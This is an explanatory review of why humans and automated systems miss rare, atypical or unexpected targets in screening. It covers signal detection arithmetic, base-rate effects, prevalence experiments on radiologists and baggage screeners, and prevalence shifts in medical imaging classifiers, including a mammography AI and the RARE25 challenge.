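# Rare, Atypical and Unexpected Targets: What Human Experts and Automated Screening Systems Miss

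## Screening for rare events: the basic ideas and the arithmetic

Screening sorts many cases, most of them harmless, into a small group that someone will examine further and a large group that nobody will. Radiologists screen mammograms for cancer, airport officers screen X-rayed bags for weapons, and security staff screen camera footage and computer logs for intruders. In each job the target, or what the screener is looking for, is rare, and software now does part of the search. Psychologists have studied for decades how people miss rare targets. Whether machines miss them in the same way depends partly on arithmetic that applies to any screener, human or machine.

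In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI on the images of 115,973 women whom five UK screening services had seen in 2015 and 2016. Follow-up records covering 39 months showed that 2,001 of the women had cancer, a prevalence of 1.7%. The system flagged about 1,082 of them (hits) and cleared about 919 (misses). Of the 113,972 women without cancer, it flagged roughly 6,500 (false alarms) and cleared about 107,500 (correct clearances).

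Every measure of a screen is calculated from those four counts. The AI's sensitivity, the share of target cases that it flags, was 54.1%, and its specificity, the share of target-free cases that it clears, was 94.3%. The first of the two people who read each mammogram at the time had a sensitivity of 43.7% and a specificity of 95.2%. The AI's positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that contain a target, works out to about 14%.

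The sensitivity of 54% looks poor partly because the researchers included cancers found between screening rounds or at the next visit three years later, some of which may not have been visible at the original screen. The same system's sensitivity was 91.3% for the cancers that the services had caught at that screen. Researchers can count a miss only if they learn in some other way that the target was there.

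### Rare, atypical and unexpected targets

Writers on screening often use "anomaly" for targets that cause different problems. A target may be rare but familiar, like an ordinary pistol in a suitcase, which any trained officer would recognise but few ever encounter. It may be atypical, meaning that it belongs to a known category but is of an uncommon kind or doesn't look like the usual members. Or it may be unexpected, meaning that it is important but nobody asked, trained or built the searcher to report it.

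Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, describe a radiologist who checks a chest X-ray for pneumonia, correctly rules it out, and fails to report clear signs of lung cancer. They distinguish this from the experiment in which people counting ball passes overlook an actor in a gorilla suit. Radiologists do not have gorillas in mind, but they know that a tumour could plausibly be present and that they should report it. Unexpected targets therefore range from findings that observers have a professional duty to report, even if the referral did not ask about them, to things that nobody had imagined. Missing a second fracture after finding one is a different kind of error, because the observer was already looking for fractures.

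Real cases combine these problems. Among patients whose doctors suspect pneumonia, as Wolfe and colleagues note, lung cancer is both less common and not what the doctors are looking for. Experiments can separate the problems. Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013), in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*, trained students to find weapons in X-rayed luggage when 100%, 50% or 20% of bags held one, then tested them all at 20%. The test used the same weapons as the training in one study and new ones in two others. This design lets experimenters separately vary how often weapons appear and what they look like, which an airport cannot do by totalling its misses.

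### Overlapping evidence

Signal detection theory explains why every screener makes mistakes. Engineers developed it for electronic signals in the 1950s, and psychologists then adopted it. It assumes that everything the observer learns about a case can be reduced to one number, the strength of the evidence for a target. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with eye pressure as evidence of glaucoma. In their hypothetical figures, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either. Any cut-off the doctor chooses will misclassify some eyes. Lowering it detects more diseased eyes but also flags more healthy ones.

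Two numbers describe such an observer. Discriminability, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average evidence from target cases and the average from target-free cases, in units of the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", which can be confused with the medical term. The criterion is the amount of evidence the observer requires before reporting a target. Its position, c, is zero when the criterion is midway between the two averages and positive when the observer requires more evidence than that.

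The standard version of the model in Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* assumes that both sets of evidence follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, d′ and c can be calculated from a screen's sensitivity and false alarm rate. The value of d′ is the difference between the two rates after each is converted into standard-deviation units. The mammography AI had a d′ of about 1.7 and a c of 0.74, compared with about 1.5 and 0.91 for the first human reader. The AI was therefore slightly better at distinguishing mammograms with cancer from those without, and it flagged cases on slightly less evidence.

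The separation matters because a change of criterion can look like a change of skill. Swets and colleagues imagine a mammogram reader who finds 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of 100 healthy women. The reader then adopts a looser criterion, finding 95 cancers but flagging 50 healthy women. Both pairs of rates correspond to a d′ of roughly 1.7, so the reader is no more skilled than before and misses fewer cancers only by raising more false alarms.

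However, a single d′ can hide large differences between targets. The AI's figures imply a d′ of about 2.9 for the cancers that the British services caught at the time, but about 0.9 for those that surfaced between screening rounds, of which it flagged a quarter. "Cancer" here is a mixture of easy and hard targets, and the two equal bell curves are a simplification.

### Where an ideal observer puts the criterion

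Take a case with evidence of some given strength. The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting that much evidence from a target case divided by the chance of getting it from a target-free one; in the glaucoma picture it is about 2 at a pressure of 30 and about 1/2 at 20. Multiplying it by the odds of a target before anyone looked, p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence, gives the odds of a target now. An ideal observer, meaning one who earns the best average payoff, flags the case when those odds are high enough to justify the risk of a false alarm. That amounts to flagging whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds this threshold:

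threshold = ((1 − p) / p) × (value of a correct clearance − value of a false alarm) / (value of a hit − value of a miss)

Swets and colleagues credit the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. With equal bell curves the logarithm of the likelihood ratio climbs in a straight line along the evidence scale, by d′ for each standard deviation. As Landy shows, the ideal criterion measured from the midpoint is then

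c = ln(threshold) / d′

Suppose that an observer is fairly capable, with a d′ of 2, and that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. The formulas then give the following results.

| Prevalence | Threshold | Criterion c | Targets missed | Target-free cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 9 | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 99 | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 3.45 | 99% | 0.0004% |

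The observer's eyesight is the same in every row. At a prevalence of 1%, 10,000 cases contain 100 targets. The ideal observer finds 10 of them and raises about 5 false alarms, so it makes about 95 mistakes, 90 of them misses. An observer who kept the criterion that is best at 50% prevalence would find 84 targets but raise about 1,570 false alarms. Someone who cleared all 10,000 cases without looking would make only 100 mistakes, because 99% of the cases contain no target.

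This result assumes that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, which few people would accept for bombs or tumours. In Landy's airport example, a false alarm means a bag search and an annoyed passenger, while a miss can mean an attack on the aircraft. To keep the miss rate at 16% when prevalence is 1%, a screener has to treat a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which offsets the 99-to-1 odds against a target. At one target in a thousand, the figure is 999. So a screener who misses most rare targets may be seeing perfectly well and behaving sensibly by the bad standard of getting the most cases right.

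Landy reports that when targets become scarce or the payoffs lopsided, people typically move their criterion in the right direction, but not as far as the ideal. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that the extra misses in experiments on rare targets still come mainly from a stricter criterion.

For a machine, somebody has to choose the criterion. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, makes this point about algorithms that score air passengers for extra screening or a no-fly list, because dangerous and harmless people will overlap on any score, however accurate. The chosen threshold can also become outdated. When Kelly and colleagues ran the mammography AI silently alongside routine screening in London, with a threshold based on older data, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at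 the other, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Its ability to rank cancers above healthy breasts had not declined during the trial, so the problem was the threshold.

Moving the criterion is a much weaker remedy for atypical targets. If d′ stays at 2 for ordinary targets and the cut-off stays at the midpoint, the screen misses 16% of them. The same cut-off misses 69% of odd-looking targets whose evidence averages only half a standard deviation above that of normal cases. An unexpected target may add nothing to the evidence that the screen measures, in which case the screen flags it only by chance, 16% of the time, as often as it flags a harmless case. Lowering the cut-off would catch more of these targets, but only by flagging more cases of every kind, including harmless ones.

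### What a low base rate does to alarms and clearances

How far a screen's results can be trusted depends heavily on the target's prevalence, or base rate. Caruso and colleagues note that prevalence is well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Suppose a screen with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% is applied to a million cases, of which one in a thousand contains a target. It flags 900 of the 1,000 targets and misses 100. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 harmless cases, which is 49,950. Only 900 of the 50,850 flagged cases contain a target, so the positive predictive value is under 2%.

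Detecting more targets would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the screen caught every target, that share would still be below 2%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99.9% instead would cut the false alarms to 999 and make nearly half of all alarms real.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through a harsher case in which a small computer network writes a million log records a day and two daily break-ins affect about ten records each. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every break-in could raise a false alarm on only about one harmless record in 100,000. If it did so on one in 1,000, only around 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson expected that the officer on duty would soon ignore the alarms, but he had to rely on studies of power stations and factories because nobody had tested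 this in computer security.

Clearances, by contrast, look excellent however few targets the screen catches, which Axelsson calls the base-rate fallacy in reverse. In the million-case example, the screen clears 949,150 cases and 100 of them contain a target, or about one in 9,500. If sensitivity fell to 50%, the figure would still be only about one in 1,900. A screen that caught no targets but raised the same false alarms would be right in 99.9% of its clearances. The mammography AI missed 46% of cancers by the 39-month count, yet over 99% of the women it cleared were free of cancer. So a supervisor who spot-checks cleared cases and finds them harmless learns very little about how many targets the screen misses.

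### Classifiers, anomaly detectors and instructed models

Automated screens differ in what they learn from. A supervised classifier learns from cases that people have labelled as containing a target or not, and rare kinds of target supply few examples. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025) describes such systems as costly to build and weak at detecting events absent from their training data. An anomaly detector learns what normal cases look like and flags departures. It needs no examples of targets, but it does need many normal cases, and traditional designs need a separate model for each type of object, as *ABounD* (2025) points out. Axelsson adds that in computer security this approach could catch novel attacks, but an intruder may be able to train the system to treat his activity as normal. A general vision-language model, which has learned from large collections of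 images and text, works from written instructions and needs no training on the task. In the surveillance study, the researchers prompt one to describe a video and pass the written description to a second program, which compares it with a list of labels that somebody still has to write. *Q-Former Autoencoder*, a mid-2025 paper that proposes a detector trained on normal samples, prefers detectors of that kind and rates methods that have seen no data from the field as limited in medical imaging and industrial inspection.

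## Rare targets: why people miss more when there is less to find

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and Colquhoun and Baddeley reported a version of it in the 1960s in vigilance tasks, where people watch for brief signals over long periods. If their attention drifts, they can miss a signal for good. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a mammogram, by contrast, stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Rarity might therefore have mattered less in mammography.

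In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Their volunteers searched cluttered displays, somewhat like the images baggage screeners see, for as long as they liked, and learned after each answer whether it was right. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. They also ended their searches sooner after a run of correct "nothing there" answers.

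Wolfe describes a later version in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Members of the public looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage, with 20 threats hidden among either 40 bags or 1,000. They missed about 20% of the threats in the small set and about 40% in the large one. The threats were the same in both, so the extra misses came from adding harmless bags.

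False alarms usually fall at the same time. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 people found about 58% of targets at 50% prevalence and about 40% at 10%, while their false alarm rate dropped from about 2% to 0.4%. By the formulas given earlier, these averages imply that d′ hardly changes, from roughly 2.3 to 2.4, while the criterion rises from about 0.9 to 1.5.

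### Radiologists and airport screeners

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested radiologists at work because laboratory volunteers know that little depends on their answers. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal screening workload of a 14-radiologist hospital practice. Each case carried a fictitious name and went to one radiologist. The cases were added slowly enough that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing anything unusual about an inserted case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, at a prevalence of 50%.

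The practice missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, while the six readers missed 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. At least one laboratory reader found each of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed, and seven were found by all six. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), though a difference of that size could be chance. In signal detection terms, the criterion rose from about −0.3 in the laboratory to about 0.2 in the clinic. The estimated d′ was also lower in the clinic, about 1.4 against 1.8, but 50 cancers are too few to establish such a difference.

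Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. They argue that motivation cannot explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. But the design cannot rule out that radiologists flagged more cases in the laboratory, regardless of prevalence, because a false alarm there would not send a healthy woman for further tests. This may explain some of the difference between 12% and 30%. A fair test would put the high-prevalence cases into the clinic too, but radiologists who suddenly found cancer in every second mammogram would immediately realize that the cases were not routine. The 30% also does not estimate how many cancers radiologists miss in general, because the researchers chose cases to span a range of difficulty and included some earlier mammograms that the original readers had passed as normal.

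Newly trained airport screeners show a similar pattern. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which they searched five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were scarce in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected threats better in that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, when threats were scarce again. However, according to Caruso and colleagues, the screeners received feedback on their answers only in the fourth set, so the study shows the combined effect of feedback and more threats.

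### What changes is mostly the criterion

The best summary of the laboratory evidence is a meta-analysis that Caruso and colleagues published in July 2026. They pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low-prevalence condition (1% to 30%) and one at around 50%. They compared results across experiments using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores. For the criterion, g was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), meaning that people were stricter about reporting a target when targets were rare. By the usual rule of thumb, an effect beyond 0.8 in either direction is large. For discriminability, g was 0.13, with a confidence interval that includes zero (−0.11 to 0.37). Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices.

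The true shift in criterion is probably smaller than 1.80. Small studies in the collection reported larger shifts than big ones, as would happen if small studies with weak results tended to stay unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. Still, they estimate that 95% of future studies should find a g between −3.50 and −0.10, so the direction of the shift is much more certain than its size.

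Results on individual tasks can also differ from the average. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, bar staff, access-control staff and people outside security work compared faces with identity documents. When mismatches were rare, participants were less willing to report one and also worse at telling mismatches from matches. The security staff were no better at telling them apart than anyone else.

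A more serious gap is that few studies in the meta-analysis tested prevalences below 1%, where cancer screening and baggage checks operate. Most of the low-prevalence conditions lay between 2% and 5%. The shift in criterion grew by about 0.05 for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. If that linear trend continued, a drop from 1% to 0.1% would add almost nothing to the shift, because the two are less than one point apart. But the ideal criterion moves about as far between 1% and 0.1% as between 10% and 1%. The pooled data do not show which of these patterns people follow below 1%.

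### Two thresholds

A search consists of many small decisions rather than a single decision about the whole image. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) sets out the leading account, which gives the searcher one threshold for reporting a target and another for ending the search. A screener looking at a bag attends to one object and compares the evidence that it is a weapon with the amount she requires. If there is enough, she reports a weapon and the search ends. If not, she moves to the next object. She also has a limit on how long she is willing to search, and when she reaches it she clears the bag, whether or not she has looked at everything.

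Rarity changes both of the screener's thresholds. She demands more evidence before calling an object a weapon, so she may look straight at a gun and reject it. She also stops searching sooner, so she may never look at the gun at all. Modest changes in both can raise her miss rate a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she looks at 90% of weapons and identifies 90% of those as weapons, so she finds 81%. If the figures fall to 80% and 75%, she finds only 60%, and her miss rate rises from 19% to 40%.

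The timing of answers supports this account. Wolfe and Van Wert found that people's criterion and the time they took to declare a target absent varied with prevalence, while their d′ and the time they took to report a target they had found did not. If people were hurrying through the whole task, they should have reported targets faster too. Eye-tracking provides more direct evidence of early quitting. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews that research and reports that searchers look at fewer objects per display as prevalence falls.

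When nearly every display contains a target, people raise so many false alarms that some are probably guessing "present" after finding nothing. The account is incomplete because it does not allow for such guesses; under it, anyone who gives up a search answers "absent". This omission matters little for rare targets, but the guessing suggests that searchers use what they know about prevalence even after they have stopped looking.

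The distinction between the thresholds matters in practice because making screeners spend longer on each bag might help them catch weapons they would otherwise never look at, but would help much less with weapons they look at and dismiss.

### Are the misses only hasty key presses?

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) proposed a much less worrying explanation. Someone who has pressed the "absent" key fifty times in a row may press it again out of habit and notice the target a moment too late. If these misses are response errors rather than failures to see the target, letting people correct their last answer should remove most of the prevalence effect.

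Twenty young adults looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Each person searched 200 displays at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%. Half of them could reverse their previous answer by pressing a key during the next display.

| Share of targets missed | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction possible | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Correction possible, before corrections | 8% | 19% | 27% |
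| Correction possible, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

Corrections removed well over half of the misses at the lowest prevalence, and 94% of all corrections turned a miss into a hit. Even people without a correction key slowed down by an average of 161 milliseconds after missing a rare target. Nobody had told them they were wrong, so they must have noticed the error on some of those trials.

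Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no effect on misses once people can correct themselves, but their data don't support so strong a claim. The corrected miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%. The rise was not statistically significant, but with only ten people in the group, a real effect of that size could easily fail to reach significance. The experiment does show that slips of the hand account for many of the misses in a fast, repetitive task with an average response time under three seconds.

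Fleck and Mitroff noted that radiologists work more slowly, spending 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and doubted that haste explained their errors. They suggested that prevalence might not matter in radiology at all, citing a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which it had no significant effect on accuracy. But Gur's team had measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which describes how well readers rank diseased cases above healthy ones and does not depend on where they set the criterion. Evans and colleagues report that when the same team reanalysed the data in 2008, the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in the way a criterion shift would produce. In their own clinical study, they then found the extra misses among radiologists who were writing reports on what they took to be real patients.

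Other attempts to separate haste from perception also count against the key-press account. Wolfe's group penalised people for answering too quickly, but their miss rates stayed relatively high. Fleck and Mitroff replied that these people may have simply waited before starting to search, which would not improve the search itself. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) presents four experiments, some with eye tracking during ordinary search and others with images shown in a rapid stream, and, as its title indicates, attributes the effect to perception. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, cite that work when they conclude that motor errors have not succeeded as a general explanation. Haste seems to add to the prevalence effect in quick tasks, and a correction key is a simple remedy for that part of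 it.

### When rarity makes people flag more

In some experiments, rarity has the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, the researchers then gradually cut that share to 6%. By the end, those students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a steady mixture did not change their judgments. The researchers use the term "prevalence-induced concept change" for this tendency to widen a category as its members become scarce.

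The effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become less common, told them to answer consistently, or offered $10 bonuses to the five most consistent. Making blue dots more common reversed it. The effect also appeared in more complicated judgments. As threatening faces became rare, students began to classify more neutral faces as threats, and as unethical research proposals became rare, people reviewing them rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

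In one set of experiments, rarity made people stricter, and in another it made them looser. One difference is that Levari and colleagues never told people whether their answers were right. Lyu and colleagues tested whether that was the cause by repeating the coloured-dot task with and without feedback after each answer, cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. After the cut, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback and more if they didn't. Discriminability hardly changed in either case.

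They propose that people monitor both their answers and their errors, and that when targets are rare, the two kinds of monitoring shift people's judgment in opposite directions. Take someone who misses 16% of targets and wrongly flags 16% of harmless cases. In 1,000 cases at a prevalence of 50%, she says "yes" 500 times and makes 80 misses and 80 false alarms. At 10%, without any change in how she judges, she says "yes" only 228 times and makes 16 misses and 144 false alarms. If nobody tells her which answers are wrong, she can notice only that she is saying "yes" less than half as often. She may suspect that she has become too strict and start saying "yes" more readily. If someone does tell her, she learns that nine out of ten of her errors are false alarms, and she says "yes" less readily.

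One rival explanation, discussed by Albrecht and Spektor (2025) in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, is that people judge each item against others they have seen recently, so a bluish-purple dot looks bluer in a run of purple ones. Later work by Levari supports this. Extending the blue end of the range, so that ambiguous dots no longer looked relatively blue, reduced or removed the effect. Albrecht and Spektor also point out that concept change occurs in judgments of women's body size but apparently not men's, which is hard to explain as an automatic response to frequencies alone.

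Whatever the mechanism, feedback matters in tasks closer to screening. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a letter T among Ls at prevalences of 80% and 20%. At the lower prevalence, the 106 people who received feedback missed more targets, while the 98 who received none missed no more but raised more false alarms. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked experts and novices to identify cancerous blood cells. With feedback, both groups became stricter about calling a cell cancerous at low prevalence, and neither shifted significantly without it. In the meta-analysis, the criterion shift was larger in experiments with feedback on every trial than in those without, by a g of 0.97. That estimate is rough (confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86) and comes from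 one of 24 such tests, of which about one would reach significance by chance, so the experiments that varied feedback directly are better evidence.

The prevalence effect also occurs without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and their participants still missed targets three times as often at 2% prevalence as at 50%. They had, however, told participants before each set how common targets would be. Plausibly, feedback works mainly by teaching people how rare targets are, and an announcement can do the same. Caruso and colleagues favour a similar view, and cite a simulated mammography task in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report a target. But Levari and colleagues also warned people about rarity, and their participants still widened the category. The kind of target may explain the difference, since a hammer is a tool however few tools there are,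 but the boundary between blue and purple is not fixed.

### Workplaces that seldom learn of their misses

Few screeners get the instant, complete feedback that people get in laboratory experiments. Lyu and colleagues remark that anyone who could provide it would not need the screener. Caruso and colleagues infer that experiments with feedback on every trial may exaggerate the prevalence effect in many real jobs. The effect may still occur in those jobs, however. The radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues missed far more cancers in their ordinary work, where they got no feedback on the ones they missed, than in the laboratory. Their training and years of practice had already taught them that cancer is rare in screening.

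Screeners also learn about their false alarms sooner and more often than about their misses. An officer who sends a bag for a search learns within minutes that it held only a hair dryer. A radiologist who misses a cancer may hear about it years later, or never. If Lyu and colleagues are right that people become stricter when they see that most of their errors are false alarms, then prompt feedback on false alarms and almost none on misses should make screeners even stricter than full feedback does. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Lyu and colleagues list delayed and incomplete feedback among the open questions.

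Habits from training may also persist. In experiments, people who had just worked with feedback at 10% prevalence kept a strict criterion when the feedback stopped. The airport screeners kept some of the benefit of the threat-rich set in the next one. A screener's criterion may therefore depend on how common targets were when she last received feedback, which could be a poor guide if she has moved from an emergency department to routine screening.

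The likely direction of error also depends on what the operator is looking for. A gun is clearly defined, and the main danger when guns are rare is that screeners will miss them. "Suspicious behaviour" on a camera feed is vaguely defined, like the threatening faces, and the operator may never find out whether the person she flagged meant harm. As real trouble becomes rarer, she may begin to flag people she would once have ignored. A supervisor who counts only the flags would see a steady rate and could conclude that trouble was as common as ever. With guns, the count misleads in the other direction, because a fall in the number found could mean that fewer are coming through or that screeners now need more evidence before they report one.

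## Rare targets: whether machines have a prevalence effect

After a long run of cases without a target, people want stronger evidence before reporting one. Most automated screens cannot react this way because their scoring does not depend on earlier cases. An image classifier applies the same calculation to each mammogram or bag scan whether the last thousand contained five hundred targets or none. Machines can still miss more targets when targets are rare, but how this happens depends on whether targets were rare in the examples the machine learned from or are rare in the cases it screens.

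### Rare in training and rare in use

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its average error over the training cases. If only 5% of them contain a target, a classifier that calls everything normal is right 95% of the time. Training on such data lowers the classifier's scores, so a cut-off of 50% misses more targets than it would after training on equal numbers of target and normal cases. Developers often compensate by repeating each rare target many times in the training data, or by giving missed targets more weight in the error. The scores then suit a population in which targets are artificially common. Neither method supplies new examples, so the classifier may still be poor at recognising kinds of target that were very rare in the training data.

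A classifier does not change when targets become rarer in use. If targets become rarer but both they and the harmless cases look the same as before, the earlier screen, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, still misses one target in ten, but a smaller share of its alarms are real.

| Prevalence | Targets missed, cut-off unchanged | Alarms that are real, cut-off unchanged | Targets missed if operators insist that at least half of alarms are real |
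|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 95% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 67% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 15% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.8% | 69% |

The last column shows how a machine screen, like human searchers, can miss a larger share of targets when they are rarer. At a prevalence of 1%, about 85% of the alarms are false, and the staff who check them will probably complain. If the operators raise the cut-off until half of the alarms are real, the screen misses about a third of the targets (assuming equal bell curves, as before). At one target in a thousand, the same policy makes it miss more than two-thirds. The classifier is the same in every row, so the extra misses come from a decision about workload, whereas in the human experiments the searchers themselves changed.

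Real operators make such decisions, as the London team did when it raised the mammography AI's threshold. That was a reasonable response to an outdated setting, but raising the threshold on the same scores can never catch more cancers and may catch fewer.

### Correcting a score for a new base rate

Many classifiers give each case a score between 0 and 1 that users read as a probability. If the scores are well calibrated, 90% of the cases that score 0.90 contain a target. But this can hold only at one prevalence. Statisticians have a simple correction for moving to another, which works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

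log-odds at new prevalence = log-odds at old prevalence + ln(p_new / (1 − p_new)) − ln(p_old / (1 − p_old))

Suppose a model trained and calibrated at 50% prevalence gives a case a score of 0.90, but the prevalence is now 1%. The score corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of 2.20. The prior log-odds were 0 at the old prevalence and are −4.60 at the new one, so the corrected log-odds are 2.20 − 4.60 = −2.40. The probability that the case contains a target is therefore about 0.08, or one in twelve.

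The correction adds the same amount to every case, so it doesn't change their order or any measure of how well the model separates targets from harmless cases. But it does change which cases pass a fixed cut-off. If the software still flags only cases above 50%, a case now needs an original score above 0.99 to be flagged. For a screen with a d′ of 2, this raises the miss rate from 16% to 90%, the same increase as for the ideal observer who regards a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Accurate probabilities with a default cut-off can therefore produce a larger prevalence effect than people showed in the experiments.

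The remedy is to set the cut-off according to how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the screen should flag every case whose corrected probability exceeds 1%. These are exactly the cases that scored above 0.50 before the correction.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effects of ignoring such changes. They trained neural networks on 30 public medical image tasks, from X-rays to microscopy, and validated them on balanced test sets. They then removed images from a separate set until the most common class was up to ten times as common as the rarest. Calibration worsened as the difference in prevalence between the two sets grew. The most popular correction, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's raw scores by a single number, so it cannot add the constant that the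 formula requires. A version that added the constant and weighted each class by its expected prevalence kept the error close to zero, and it still worked when the prevalence estimate was slightly wrong.

A cut-off the researchers had tuned on the balanced images was no longer the best one after the shift. Choosing the most probable class from corrected scores reduced the average penalty for errors by 25% compared with uncorrected scores. That calculation counted every error equally. A hospital more concerned about misses than false alarms could use the same method with a larger penalty for misses, which would give a looser cut-off.

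Accuracy and F1 also proved unreliable. Accuracy after the shift differed from accuracy on the balanced test set by up to 0.18 with the original scores and 0.41 with the corrected ones. Part of the larger gap is probably an improvement, since a corrected model gains accuracy by choosing the common class more often. F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, changed by up to 0.46. Measures that treat each class separately, such as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), stayed stable. Few developers seem to allow for these effects. Only one of the 53 publications that Godau and colleagues found using the same data sets explicitly mentioned recalibration.

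Their experiment is a mild test in two respects. Its ten-to-one ratio is far less extreme than the ratio in cancer screening. Thinning out a data set also changes only the proportions of the classes, whereas a hospital that adopts a model may also have different scanners and patients at a different stage of disease. The formula cannot correct for those differences, so the researchers still recommend testing on local data.

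### RARE25: a competition at one target in a hundred

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet, caused by long-term acid reflux, that raises the risk of cancer. Well under 1% of patients develop cancer in a given year, so doctors who regularly examine people with the condition using a camera see mostly harmless tissue. In the RARE25 challenge, teams built systems to find early neoplasia (cancer or the abnormal growth that precedes it) in single images. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (CADe is computer-aided detection).

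For training, the teams received 2,937 images without neoplasia and 158 with it, from two Dutch hospitals. Eleven teams from seven countries submitted a final system, which the organisers ran on a hidden test set of 23,176 normal images and 3,232 with neoplasia. Neoplasia made up 12% of the test set, a higher share than in the training data. To imitate routine surveillance, the organisers also drew 1,000 smaller samples of the neoplasia images and combined each with all the normal ones, giving one neoplasia image for every hundred normal ones. They ranked the teams by positive predictive value at the cut-off that caught 90% of the neoplasia.

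The winner was the Intelligent Medical Systems group at the German Cancer Research Center, which includes Godau and several others who worked on the 30-task study. Its system combined 40 networks, half of them trained on a large collection of endoscopy images. The system's AUROC was 0.920, meaning that, given one random image with neoplasia and one without, it would score the one with neoplasia higher 92% of the time. At 90% sensitivity, its positive predictive value was 0.32 on the full test set but only 0.035 when there were a hundred images without neoplasia for every one with it, and no team reached 0.04 at that ratio.

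The share of flagged images that contained neoplasia fell ninefold, from 32% to 3.5%, because there were 14 times fewer images with neoplasia to find. The system's false alarm rate hardly changed. On the full test set, 90% of the 3,232 images with neoplasia is about 2,909 hits. If those were 32% of all flagged images, the system flagged about 9,090 images, of which about 6,180 were false alarms. That is 27% of the normal images. At a hundred normal images to one with neoplasia, there were about 232 images with neoplasia and 209 hits. If those were 3.5% of the flagged images, there were about 5,750 false alarms, or 25% of the normal images. The small difference between 27% and 25% probably comes from resampling and rounding.

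The substantial drop in performance that Jaspers and colleagues report under realistic prevalence was in predictive value. The change in prevalence did not reduce the systems' ability to tell the images apart, but using images from a different source did. A University of Tokyo team's model had an average AUROC of 0.946 on held-out parts of the training data and 0.771 on a separate set of development images. Its positive predictive value on the development images was 0.011, barely above the 0.01 that random flagging would achieve at a ratio of a hundred to one. The team's final system still came second.

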